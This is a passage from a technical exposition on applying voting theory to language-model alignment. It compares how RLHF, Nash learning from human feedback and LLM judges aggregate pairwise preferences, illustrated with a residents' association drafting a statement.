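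The minority regains its protection if the model often writes something milder than the majority wants. If only 30 percent of the statements are insulting, 49 percent of the voters can block them easily. The protection therefore depends on how often the model writes texts the minority can accept, and whoever writes the prompt has a large influence on that. A group that wants the protection to be effective should agree on the model and the prompt before anyone sees the drafts.

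## Training a language model on pairwise preferences

The methods described so far choose among texts the model has already written, whereas training changes the model itself. A model's output is already a lottery over every text it could write, so training can shift that lottery toward the one given by a majority rule without anyone listing the candidates. The residents' association can then draw its statement from the trained model.

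Here D is the output distribution of the reference model (the model before this training), and π is the output distribution after it. One method fits a numerical score to people's comparisons and trains the model to write high-scoring texts. Another trains the model by having its own texts compete against each other for votes.

### A score that follows Borda's rule

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses scores. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns a score r(y) for each response y. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

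P(y,z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A response that leads by one point should therefore win 73 percent of the votes. The reward model is trained to produce the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. When voters disagree, there may be no scores that match every pair, and the fitted scores then only approximate the votes.

With unlimited data and a separate score for every response, the compromise is Borda's rule. The identity behind this result goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, and Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. For one pair, let t = r(y) − r(z). The average log-probability of an answer is

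P(y,z) ln σ(t) + (1 − P(y,z)) ln(1 − σ(t)),

and its slope in t is P(y,z) − σ(t). At the best fit, no small change in r(y) can help, so these slopes must average to zero over opponents z drawn from D:

E[P(y,z)] = E[σ(r(y) − r(z))].

The left side is y's Borda score. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a higher Borda score always means a higher r. (The proof assumes that finite best-fitting scores exist. They don't if one group of responses wins every vote against the rest, because the fit then keeps improving as the scores move apart.)

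A Condorcet winner can therefore receive a lower score than another response. In an earlier example, three voters rank x, y, z and two rank y, z, x, so x beats each of the other responses 3–2, but y has the highest Borda score. If all three responses are equally likely under D, the best-fitting scores are 0.31 for y, 0 for x and −1.24 for z.

| Pair | Actual share who prefer the first | Share the scores predict |
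|---|---|---|
| x and y | 60% | 42% |
| x and z | 60% | 78% |
| y and z | 100% | 82% |

The scores give the wrong majority preference between x and y because y's unanimous win over z raises y's score. More data would not help, since these are already the scores for unlimited data.

The second stage makes the error larger. Training usually maximises the average score minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/D(y)), which measures how far π has moved from D. The best π is proportional to D(y) exp(r(y)/λ). With λ = 0.1, the model writes y about 95 percent of the time, and this share approaches 100 percent as λ shrinks to zero. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model, reaches the same distribution in this idealised setting.

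### Majority labels, cycles and unanimity

Many developers replace the votes on each pair with a single label for the majority's choice. The proof still applies, but P(y,z) is now 1 or 0, and its average is the share of responses that y beats. Halpern and colleagues point out that training then follows Copeland's rule. In the five-draft example, fitting scores to majority labels instead of votes changes the top draft from c to a.

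This requires enough votes on each pair. If one random voter labels each pair, the labels average out to the vote shares, which gives Borda's rule again. With three random voters per pair, the label agrees with a 60–40 majority 65 percent of the time, and y still has the highest score in the example with x, y and z. With five voters, it agrees 68 percent of the time, which is just enough for x to overtake y.

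Labeling each pair of texts with the majority's preference can't remove cycles, which are likely in long slates when rankings are random. No single score can reproduce a cycle, but Liu and colleagues prove that when there are no cycles, some score matches every majority preference.

Real reward models also can't learn a separate score for every text, so they compute scores from features the texts share. Ge and colleagues proved that scores computed this way can violate even unanimity. Halpern and colleagues present their result for scores that are a weighted sum of fixed features, and report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended it to richer kinds of score.

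For example, suppose the score of a bus lane draft can depend only on the lane's weekly hours and its enforcement budget, with one weight for each. Three members want more of both and value an extra hour as much as an extra 5,000 euros of enforcement. The other two want less of both and dislike an extra hour as much as an extra 1,200 euros. Each member votes on all six pairs, and the last column shows the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these votes.

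| Draft | Hours | Budget (thousand euros) | Rank for three members | Rank for two members | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 4 | 1.242 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 2 | 3 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 4 | 2 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 51 | 46 | 3 | 1 | 0.734 |

All five members prefer draft 4 to draft 3, but draft 3 gets the higher score. The other five pairs, all decided 3–2, involve much larger differences and largely determine the weights. With these weights, an hour is worth about 2,000 euros, so exchanging 4,000 euros for one hour lowers the score. Other scores, such as the three members' own valuation, would match the unanimous vote, but the fitting procedure doesn't produce them. A reward model that also learns its features has more freedom than this one, so the example doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

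### Training by self-play

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues introduced at Google DeepMind, drops the score. Two models each write a response, and the payoff is the share of voters who prefer the first model's response. The goal is the model that does best against its strongest opponent:

max over π, min over π′, of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the average of P(y,z) with y drawn from π and z from π′. This is the game that defines the maximal lottery, with whole models in place of single drafts. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that its solution over all texts up to a fixed length is the maximal lottery. Voters may be indifferent between some texts, provided that they then choose at random.

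Nobody can solve this game directly for every possible text, so the model plays against itself. In one update of the method that Maura-Rivero and colleagues use, the model writes several responses to the prompt. The reward for each is the average share of voters who prefer it to the others in the batch, which estimates how well it does against the model's current output. Reinforcement learning then makes the responses with high rewards more likely. In an idealised version, the new probability of y is proportional to

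π(y) exp(s W(y)),

where W(y) is the share of voters who prefer y to a random draw from π, and s is the step size.

Starting from equal probabilities for x, y and z, the first update with s = 1 works out as follows.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| W, counting a tie as half | 56.7% | 63.3% | 30.0% |
| Probability after | 35.3% | 37.7% | 27.0% |

The first step favours y, the Borda winner, because opponents are still drawn from D. But y leads only because it beats z more often than x does, and z is becoming rarer. The difference W(x) − W(y) equals 0.1 − 0.5π(z), so x gains on y once z's probability falls below 20 percent, which happens after three updates. By the seventh update, x is the most likely response, and after about 55 it has 99 percent of the probability. RLHF never makes this shift from y to x, because its scores are always based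 on the opponents in the original comparisons.

Liu and colleagues prove that when there are no ties, NLHF mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner (a response that beats all the others), and that the mixture then includes at least three responses. This preserves minority preferences, as they describe it, only in a limited sense, because the mixing depends on majority cycles rather than on the size of the minority. If 51 percent of voters prefer one response to every other, NLHF produces only that response, whatever the remaining 49 percent prefer. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, show that no smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique solution that matches a chosen target distribution.

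### The penalty for leaving the reference model

In practice NLHF also uses a KL penalty. Each player pays λ times its divergence from D, and the game then has a unique solution, which satisfies

π(y) ∝ D(y) exp(W(y)/λ).

The strength of the penalty can change which text is most probable. In the example with x, y and z, λ = 0.1 gives x a probability of 64 percent, y 31 percent and z 5 percent. As λ increases, y overtakes x at λ ≈ 0.43, and at λ = 1 y has 37 percent and x has 36 percent. A strong penalty keeps the opponent close to D, so W(y) is close to y's Borda score and NLHF behaves like Borda's rule. With a weak penalty, NLHF is close to the maximal lottery.

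The formula also limits how much training can raise the probability of a rare text. Since W(y) lies between 0 and 1, π(y) is at most e^(1/λ) times D(y). With λ = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, so a text that the reference model writes once in a million draws can have a probability of at most 2.2 percent after training, even if every voter prefers it to everything else.

Whether this pull toward D is desirable depends on D. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a pretrained model to a random dictatorship that weights authors by how much they wrote. An association has no particular reason to give those authors a say in its bus-lane statement, but it may still want the reference model's fluent prose.

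### How many updates training takes

The usual measure of progress is the duality gap. Without a penalty, it is twice the amount by which the highest average win rate of any response against the model exceeds 50%. A duality gap of 0.02 then means that no response beats the model's output by more than 51–49 on average.

In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare how many updates recent methods need to reach a duality gap of δ. The table leaves out logarithmic factors and constants.

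| Method | Updates | Which model has the guarantee | Inner optimisation at each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) | 1/δ² | average of all versions | yes |
| Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) | 1/δ² | final version | yes |
| ONPO, based on optimistic mirror descent | 1/δ | average of all versions | yes |
| Extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO) | 1/δ | final version | no |
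| Optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU) | log(1/δ), after a start-up period | final version | no |

The third column matters because self-play can keep circling without settling. When preferences form a cycle, as the model writes response a more often, the response that beats a becomes more rewarding, then the response that beats that one, and so on. The average of all versions of the model may be close to the maximal lottery while the latest version is far from it. Using the average means storing every version and picking one at random for each response.

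OMWU reduces this chasing by making each update in two steps. It first takes a trial step based on the previous opponent. Then it returns to the starting point and takes the real step against the trial version, which serves as an estimate of the opponent's next version.

The theorem's fast rate requires a maximal lottery that gives every response a positive probability. Chen and colleagues show that such a lottery must tie with every response, so the condition fails if even one response loses to it on average. The five-draft example doesn't meet the condition because c and e lose to the lottery. Neither does any slate with a Condorcet winner and at least one other response, nor the set of all possible paragraphs, most of which are gibberish. The bound on the start-up period also grows at least as fast as the eighth power of the number of responses, although Chen and colleagues expect a better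 analysis to reduce it. For open-ended text, the theorem is therefore better evidence about how the update behaves within a cycle than about how long training would take.

### How many comparisons it takes

These counts assume that the learner has the vote shares for every pair. In practice, it has to estimate them by collecting votes on texts it chooses to generate. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that collecting these votes can take far more work than the updates themselves.

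They study iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), which samples pairs from the current model, asks which response people prefer, and updates the model directly from the answers. For some preferences, the duality gap stays above a constant with probability at least 1 − δ until the number of samples exceeds about

(δ/4) e^(1/(4λ)).

Here δ is the probability of error, not the duality gap, which includes the penalty. The bound is trivial at λ = 0.1, but it is 900 million at λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. A weaker penalty lets the solution depend more on texts that D almost never produces, which a learner may never see if it samples only from its current model. This is a worst case, but it matches the earlier finding that no slate can protect a group from a rival text that the model almost never generates.

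The proposed method, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), adds a second model that searches for opponents in poorly tested parts of the game. ENPO compares this explorer's responses with those of earlier versions of the main model. The main model's update includes a term that keeps recent responses likely, so that exploration doesn't destabilise training. This approach removes the exponential dependence on 1/λ. A more demanding version, BENPO, limits the total regret after T rounds to order log T.

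Both results assume a finite set of possible models that includes the reference model, the solution and nearly every ideal update. They also assume a limit on how much a text's probability can differ between models. These assumptions are common in learning theory, but nobody can check them for a large neural network. The exploration also relies on the explorer's ability to generate useful texts that the main model has neglected.

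### Errors in a learned preference model

Many NLHF methods train a second network to predict P(y,z), so that the model can play many rounds without new votes each time. Small prediction errors do little harm. If every prediction is within 5 percentage points of the true share, the model loses by at most 55–45 on average, as with direct estimates from duels.

A sparse set of comparisons can't guarantee accuracy on every pair. Halpern and colleagues note that the network has to generalise from the texts, prompts and people in its data to new ones. Low average error isn't enough either, because training searches for responses that the network rates highly. Suppose the network is right about almost everything but wrongly predicts that 51 percent of voters prefer one nonsensical text to each of its rivals. That text is the Condorcet winner of the learned game, so training without a penalty would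 put all the probability on it.

The KL penalty gives some protection against the network's mistakes. If the texts that the network misjudges make up a share ε of D, the trained model writes them with probability at most ε e^(1/λ). With λ = 0.1 and ε equal to one in a million, this is 2.2 percent. With λ = 0.05 the bound exceeds 100 percent, so there is no guarantee. The factor e^(1/λ) also limits how much training can raise the probability of a rare but excellent text, so a group that lowers λ to loosen this limit also loosens the limit on misjudged texts.

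Some errors do no harm to the majority rule. Shi and colleagues replace the payoff P(y,z) with Ψ(P(y,z)) for a general function Ψ, and ask which functions still lead to the right responses. The game selects every Condorcet winner if and only if

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t ≥ 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2.

Suppose x is the Condorcet winner. The first player can guarantee at least Ψ(1/2) by playing x. If the first player puts any probability on another response, an opponent can keep the payoff below Ψ(1/2) by playing x, so only x is optimal. This argument depends on x winning each comparison, not on the margin. A preference network that correctly predicts that x wins each comparison will therefore lead to x, even if it predicts 90 percent where the true share is 55 percent.

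When there is no Condorcet winner, the model should at least stay within the Smith set. For a function Ψ that is continuous at 1/2, Shi and colleagues prove that this holds in general if and only if Ψ also satisfies

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2).

One player's advantage must equal the other's disadvantage. The raw vote share t and its log-odds ln(t/(1 − t)) both meet this condition. If voters follow a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds payoff is r(y) − r(z), so the game has the same solution as RLHF without a penalty. RLHF and NLHF therefore give different solutions only when a single score can't describe the voters' preferences.

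A preference network meets the symmetry condition if its predictions for y against z and for z against y add up to one. Shi and colleagues point out that several networks in use don't guarantee this. An easy fix is to subtract the second prediction from one and average the result with the first, though the average can still favour the wrong response. For generated text, staying within the Smith set may rule out few responses, since a majority cycle can include almost all of them.

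### What voters gain on average

A majority rule can pass over a text that a few people love. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, proved the limit of about η/2 on this loss that the previous section described. In their model, a voter prefers y to z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))), where the utilities u lie between 0 and 1. For NLHF, the ratio of the best possible average utility to the average that training achieves is at most

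(η/2)(1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)).

If voters choose the worst text over the best one 1 percent of the time, then η ≈ 4.6 and the ratio is at most 2.34. The bound for RLHF without a penalty is then the square of 2.34, about 5.5.

The proof rests on two straight lines. The curve σ is steepest at zero, where its slope is L = 1/4. Over the whole range from 0 to η, its average slope is only ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η. These slopes limit how often a voter with given utilities can prefer y to z:

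P(y ≻ z) − 1/2 ≤ η(L u(y) − ℓ u(z)).

Averaging over voters replaces u with average utility. If y comes from the NLHF model and z from the model with the highest average utility, the left side is at least zero, because the NLHF model doesn't lose to any opponent on average. So L times the NLHF model's average utility is at least ℓ times the highest average utility, and the ratio of the highest to the NLHF model's is at most L/ℓ, which is the formula above.

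With one question per voter, no method can improve on this worst case, because the answers can fail to identify a valuable text. Suppose a small minority gets utility 1 from one text and nothing from the others, while everyone else gets a tiny utility from every text except that one. With the right group sizes, every pair splits 50–50, so the comparisons don't show which text the minority loves, even though that text's average utility is L/ℓ times that of any other.

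When a KL limit keeps the model near D, the NLHF bound still holds against other models kept equally close. RLHF can do far worse under such a limit. Suppose nearly all the comparisons pit one of two modest drafts against a popular third draft that the reference model almost never writes. Nearly everyone slightly likes the first draft, while a tiny minority loves the second. Because of the minority's votes, the second draft can win more often against the popular one than the first does, and so get a higher score. The limit prevents the model from writing the popular draft often, so RLHF favors the second. The loss can grow exponentially with η.

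That example requires comparisons drawn from a distribution very different from D. Gölz and colleagues do not settle how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from D itself, as they would if the association compared drafts from its own model. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's loss has no upper limit.

These ratios assume unlimited data. With finite data, the error term in the NLHF bound is small only when the number of voters is well above 1/μ². Here each voter answers one question, and μ is the probability of drawing the least likely response for a comparison. If μ is one in a million, making the error term small takes more than 10^12 answers. The welfare guarantee is therefore informative about a moderate number of reasonably common responses, but not about every text a model could write.

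### What the training experiments test

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared RLHF with self-play on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The model had to name a favourite colour. For each simulated population, the researchers generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and one voter. They trained one copy of the model with each method, without a KL penalty.

| Voters' rankings | Majorities | RLHF model | Self-play model |
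|---|---|---|---|
| 3: blue, red, green; 2: red, green, blue | blue beats both | red almost always | blue almost always |
| 3: blue, red; 2: red, blue | blue beats red | blue almost always | blue almost always |
| 1: red, blue, green; 1: green, red, blue; 1: blue, green, red | cycle | green always | each colour about a third of the time |

The first population is the example with x, y and z, and both methods behaved as the theory predicts. Adding green, which no one ranks first, switched the RLHF model from blue to red and left the self-play model unchanged. In the cycle, all three colours have the same Borda score, so small random differences in training probably determined which one the RLHF model produced.

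These results confirm that both training procedures can reach the outcomes of their voting rules in a real language model. The experiment didn't test the difficulties that come with an unlimited supply of texts. With only three colours, each pair received nearly 700 comparisons, enough to make the direction of a 60–40 majority almost certain. The self-play model received the exact vote shares from the data, while the RLHF model relied on a learned reward model, so the effect of errors in a learned preference network wasn't tested. Ten percent of each self-play batch was a uniform sample of the three colours, which removed the problem of finding rare responses.

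Chen and colleagues tested convergence on artificial preference tables, some with 10 responses and others with 100 responses and a neural network as the player. They built most of the tables to have a lottery that uses every response. On the smaller tables, OMWU's duality gap shrank exponentially, as the theorem predicts, while the gap for methods with a penalty of λ = 0.001 stopped shrinking at a level that depended on λ. OMWU also did best with the neural network. SPPO, MPO and ONPO failed to converge even after extensive tuning, possibly because the researchers allowed only 10 inner steps per update. The tables gave every method the true preferences, and Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the test on a language model.

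Nan and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary use. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, using DENPO, a simplified version of ENPO. DENPO consistently outperformed the RLHF and NLHF methods they compared it with on several benchmarks, using the same amount of computation. This supports the idea that deliberate exploration helps. But DENPO only approximates the explorer from the theorem, and benchmarks don't measure how badly the model would lose to its strongest rival.

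A group could test part of the guarantee by repeatedly drawing one text from the trained model and one from D, and asking a random voter to choose between them. As with a Borda score, 738 such duels are enough to measure the trained model's share of the vote to within 5 percentage points. A high share would show that training improved on the model's usual output. It would not show that the model has reached the maximal lottery, because y in the three-response example also does well against D and still loses to x. Testing that requires searching for a rival that beats the trained model, which is the same search that makes training resource-intensive.

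## Experiments with simulated voters and model judges

The sampling guarantees cover the worst case, so they can require thousands of drafts when a few dozen would be enough. To learn how small a sample is enough in easier cases, researchers need an electorate whose preferences they know completely, so that they can compare a choice based on a sample with the full table of votes. Few people would rank a hundred paragraphs, but a language model can produce a hundred such rankings, each in the role of a different person.

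### An electorate of 100 personas

Chooi and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. They started with 1,000 synthetic personas (written profiles of imaginary people, informed by the US census) and kept the 815 adults. For each run, they drew 100 personas as voters. The model wrote one statement on the topic from each persona's point of view. It then ranked all 100 statements on behalf of each persona by repeatedly picking the ten best and ten worst of those left. D was uniform over these 100 statements.

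The voting rules had much less information. Each chose from 20 randomly drawn statements using the rankings of 20 randomly drawn voters. The researchers drew four such samples from each of ten runs on each of six topics, for a total of 240 small elections.

Abortion, the Electoral College and healthcare were labelled polarizing because simulated voters' average agreement with statements on these topics was furthest from the middle of a 0-to-10 scale. A topic that split voters evenly between 0 and 10 would average 5 and count as not polarizing at all, so the label is weak evidence of division.

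Each winner's score was its critical ε, the smallest allowance that puts it in the proportional veto core of all 100 voters and 100 statements. Scores come in steps of one percentage point. A score of 10 percent could mean that 60 percent of the voters all prefer the same 50 percent of the statements to the winner. The table gives the mean score in percent, and lower is better.

| Rule | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare | Policing | Environment | Trust in institutions |
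|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto-by-consumption | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Borda | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Schulze | 1.08 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Instant runoff | 2.03 | 2.33 | 0.63 | 1.33 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Plurality | 8.65 | 4.60 | 1.58 | 2.68 | 1.42 | 1.28 |
| Random statement | 6.09 | 1.08 | 0.82 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.72 |

In veto-by-consumption, all voters gradually eliminate their least favourite remaining statements at the same rate until one is left. It almost always returned a member of the full electorate's core. The healthcare figure corresponds to one miss, by one step, in 40 elections. Plurality did worse than a random pick on every topic. It counts only first choices, and with 20 voters and 20 statements, a few of those can be enough to win regardless of the other voters' preferences. The rules ranked in the same order on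 human preference data from PrefLib, a public library of ballots, where each rule had access to every vote.

This ranking depends on the use of critical ε, though, which does not measure majority support. Veto-by-consumption is designed to find the core of whatever sample it gets. In the five-draft example, draft a beats both b and c by majority but has a critical ε of 20 percent, while b and c score zero. A rule can therefore do badly in this table because it selects the draft that a majority prefers. A group that wants majority rule would need to know how often each rule's winner beats the others in a vote of all 100 personas.

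The random pick's scores also indicate how similar the voters' preferences were. If all 100 voters had the same ranking, a random statement would score about 50 percent on average. The average would be about 25 percent with two equal camps holding opposite rankings, and about 0.4 percent with completely unrelated rankings. On five of the six topics the random pick averaged around 1 percent, so the simulated voters formed few large groups with shared preferences.

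The personas may have held varied views, but noise in their rankings would have the same effect. A statement helps a coalition block only if every member prefers it, so a few careless placements among 100 similar paragraphs can break up the coalition. Either way, common ground was easy to find in these electorates, and abortion is the most informative of the six topics.

### Compromises written by a model

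A model can also write a new statement instead of choosing an existing one. Chooi and colleagues tested four versions that differed in what the prompt contained. They then used a keyword search to sort the adult personas into 431 progressives, 255 conservatives and 129 others, and repeated the test with electorates of conservatives. The entries are again mean critical ε in percent, with ranges for the other five topics.

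| Method | All personas, abortion | All personas, other topics | Conservatives, abortion | Conservatives, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model given only the topic | 1.03 | 0.45–2.00 | 27.75 | 0.50–8.43 |
| Topic and 20 statements | 0.55 | 0.90–2.38 | 23.13 | 1.78–3.93 |
| The same, plus 20 voters' rankings | 0.30 | 0.25–0.95 | 19.80 | 0.48–2.95 |
| Topic and 20 voters' personas | 0.30 | 0.40–1.05 | 10.65 | 0.10–0.88 |
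| Veto-by-consumption | 0.08 | 0.00–0.14 | 0.13 | 0.00–0.03 |
| Random statement | 6.09 | 0.72–1.08 | 17.51 | 3.30–9.89 |

With the full mix of personas, the compromises look good mainly on abortion. On the other five topics, a model that saw the 20 statements but not the rankings did no better than a random pick. Even the version that saw the rankings beats Schulze on only two of the six topics in Chooi and colleagues' figures, although they describe the model-written statements as better than many standard rules, including Schulze.

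A larger problem appeared with the conservative electorates, where three of the four versions did worse on abortion than a random statement. A critical ε of about 28 percent means, for instance, that 80 percent of the voters all prefer the same 48 percent of the statements to the compromise. Chooi and colleagues had expected trouble here, reasoning that a chatbot's later training fits it to the general population. The model probably had some knowledge of conservative views, since a GPT model also played the voters, and describing the voters in the prompt cut the score by more than half. Veto-by-consumption avoided this problem because it relies on the voters' rankings rather than a model's judgment of what compromise is fair. An association can benefit from both by adding a model's compromise to the slate and letting its members vote on it.

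### Judges that contradict themselves

Each persona in that experiment had a complete ranking, so no simulated voter could have circular preferences. Many systems instead ask a model to compare two responses at a time, so the model can prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.

Such a cycle comes from a single voter, unlike the majority cycles that can arise among consistent people. It undermines results that assume consistency, such as the guarantee of a 37-text list, which requires every voter to have a ranking. A single inconsistent judge's choices could match a tournament decided by coin flips, with every victory unanimous. Even an approximately dominating set would then have to grow with log m.

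How often a model judge's preferences are intransitive depends on the judge and on how close the texts are in quality. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared answers from trios of chatbots and averaged each verdict over both orders of presentation. GPT-4-Turbo was intransitive on 4 percent of the instructions when the three chatbots were far apart in quality and on 8.5 percent when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo was intransitive on 21 to 23 percent in both cases, only slightly below the 25 percent expected from flipping a coin for each pair.

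Much of the intransitivity came from position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. On more than 96 percent of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences changed when the answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles where the order made no difference, so position bias is not the only cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the bias but made intransitivity more common.

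Model judges have difficulty comparing texts that all come from one generator. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in the hard version, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Judges were about 200 percent more inconsistent on the hard version. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judges tested, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Having the judge first write its own criteria for the question reduced order effects by 16 percent.

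Some of the highest published rates of intransitivity include contradictions involving ties. *TrustJudge*, by Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), records a tie whenever a judge's verdict changes with the order in which the two texts are shown. It then counts a violation if x ties with y and y ties with z, but x and z do not tie. Most of the violations it found came from ties. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) separated violations involving ties from those without ties for six newer judges, using school texts and student essays that people had already rated.

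| Judge | What counts as a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (Xu and colleagues) | intransitive trio | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (Xu and colleagues) | intransitive trio | 20.9–22.9% |
| GPT-4o (Wang and colleagues) | any cycle or tie contradiction among four responses | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Wang and colleagues) | any cycle or tie contradiction among four responses | 32.4% |
| Six judges (Brocai and Becker) | strict cycle in a trio | 0.0% |
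| Six judges (Brocai and Becker) | two ties and one clear preference in a trio | 3.6–29.3% |

Requiring the same verdict in both orders removes the doubtful arrows, and the cycles disappear with them, so finding zero cycles does not mean that newer judges can rank everything. The remaining tournament has many missing arrows, and a group that needs one text still has to break the ties. Two ties and a clear preference among three texts can also be reasonable. A judge may be unable to separate a 10-hour bus lane from an 11-hour one, or 11 hours from 12, and still see a difference between 10 and 12.

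When a judge reaches opposite verdicts after two responses swap order, the result normally counts as a tie. Wang and colleagues break such ties by adding the judge's probabilities for each response across both orders. Suppose the judge favours x with probability 0.9 in one order, and in the other favours y with probability 0.5 and x with 0.4. The total is 1.3 for x and at most 0.6 for y, so x wins. This method reduced GPT-4o's violations among four responses from 11.7 to 2.8 percent, and its verdicts matched the reference labels slightly more often.

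### What the contradictions do to a ranking

Inconsistent judgments make a ranking depend on which comparisons the judge makes. Many leaderboards compare every model with one fixed opponent, which amounts to computing a Borda score with D concentrated on a single response. When Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models in turn as the fixed opponent, only 20 percent kept the same position in all 20 rankings. Comparing every pair and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 95.0 to 96.4 percent. Averaged over all instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among the 20 models contained no cycle, so the contradictions on individual instructions largely cancelled out.

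Brocai and Becker go further and argue that contradictions on close pairs hardly matter. Under a Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by exactly the difference between the two scores, which is almost zero for a close pair. One of their judges, Gemma-3-4B, gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22 percent of pairs of school texts, yet its ranking correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano gave the same verdict for 78 percent of pairs, and its correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.69. Across 12 combinations of judge and text collection, consistency on widely separated pairs predicted accuracy well, but the overall rate of intransitivity did not predict it reliably. With 12 data points, the test could detect only strong relationships.

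That is reassuring for anyone who wants a rough ranking of many texts, but less so for the residents' association, which needs only the top one. If a capable model wrote all the candidate texts, every comparison between contenders for first place may be close.

*Can LLMs Rank?*, by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), tests both whether a judge's preferences form cycles within a run and whether its ranking stays the same across runs. A judge can avoid cycles but change its ranking the next time, or it can repeat the same cycles every time. Three small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared people in four datasets of emergency patients and people in need of housing support. Llama produced the fewest cycles on all four datasets, while Qwen gave the most stable rankings on all four, despite producing the most cycles on three.

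They also found that the share of cyclic trios stayed roughly constant as the number of cases grew, whereas in a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced scores it would fall towards zero. A roughly constant share is to be expected here, because the smaller sets were random subsets of the larger ones, and random subsets have the same share of cyclic trios on average. The same is true of slates drawn independently from D, so a group can measure a judge's cycle rate on a short slate and expect it to hold on a long one. At a rate of 1 percent, a slate of 16 has about six cyclic trios and a slate of 1,000 has about 1.7 million.

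### Knockout selection among sampled answers

Repeated comparisons can make up for the errors of a judge that is right more often than wrong. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) use this in *Simple and Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute* to choose one of N answers that a model has written to a question. A knockout tournament pairs the answers at random, and the model compares each pair K times. The answer with more wins advances, with ties broken at random, until one is left.

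The method rests on two assumptions about the question. The model must write a correct answer with some probability p_gen above zero. And in any comparison between a correct and an incorrect answer, it must favour the correct one with probability at least p_comp, which is above 1/2. The chance that the final answer is wrong is then at most

(1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ exp(−2K(p_comp − 1/2)²).

The first term is the chance that no candidate is correct. The second bounds the chance that a correct answer loses to an incorrect one, as in the bracket of duels described earlier. Losing to another correct answer does no harm, so only matches against incorrect answers count, and there is at most one of these in each round.

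If p_gen is 0.1 and p_comp is 0.6, then 64 candidates with 241 comparisons per match keep the total chance of failure below 5 percent. This takes about 15,200 model calls.

Chen and colleagues also show that more candidates are enough on their own, even with one comparison per match. If a share p of the answers in one round is correct and the judge is right with probability q, the share in the next round is

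p² + 2p(1 − p)q = p + (2q − 1)p(1 − p).

This exceeds p whenever q is above 1/2, so the share of correct answers rises every round, but slowly. With the same numbers and a single comparison per match, 64 candidates give a correct result only 26 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent takes 26 rounds, or 67 million candidates. Making four comparisons per match raises the result for 64 candidates from 26 to 36 percent, so repeating comparisons helps when the judge is only slightly better than chance.

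The researchers tested the method on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and a mixture of the two, using four comparisons per match. As N increased from 1 to 64, the mixture's accuracy rose from 45 to 55 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 72 to 76.5 percent on a sample of MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects. These models are now old, so the gains are more informative than the scores.

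Accuracy levelled off well short of 100 percent because some questions violate the assumptions. If the model's judgments systematically favor a wrong answer, more comparisons only make that answer more likely to win. Among questions that appeared to meet both assumptions, the mixture gained about 25 percentage points. The improvement was clear in engineering, where a judge can check two lines of reasoning against each other. Comparison helps less when the model lacks a fact needed to answer the question.

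A second version replaces the knockout bracket with a league. Each answer faces several random opponents, and the answer with the highest win rate wins. This is Borda's rule applied to a sample of the pairings. The league can succeed even if a wrong answer beats a correct one, as long as some correct answers have a higher average win rate than every wrong answer. Its results were close to those of the knockout. With 16 candidates, comparing each answer with four or five others worked about as well as comparing it with all 15.

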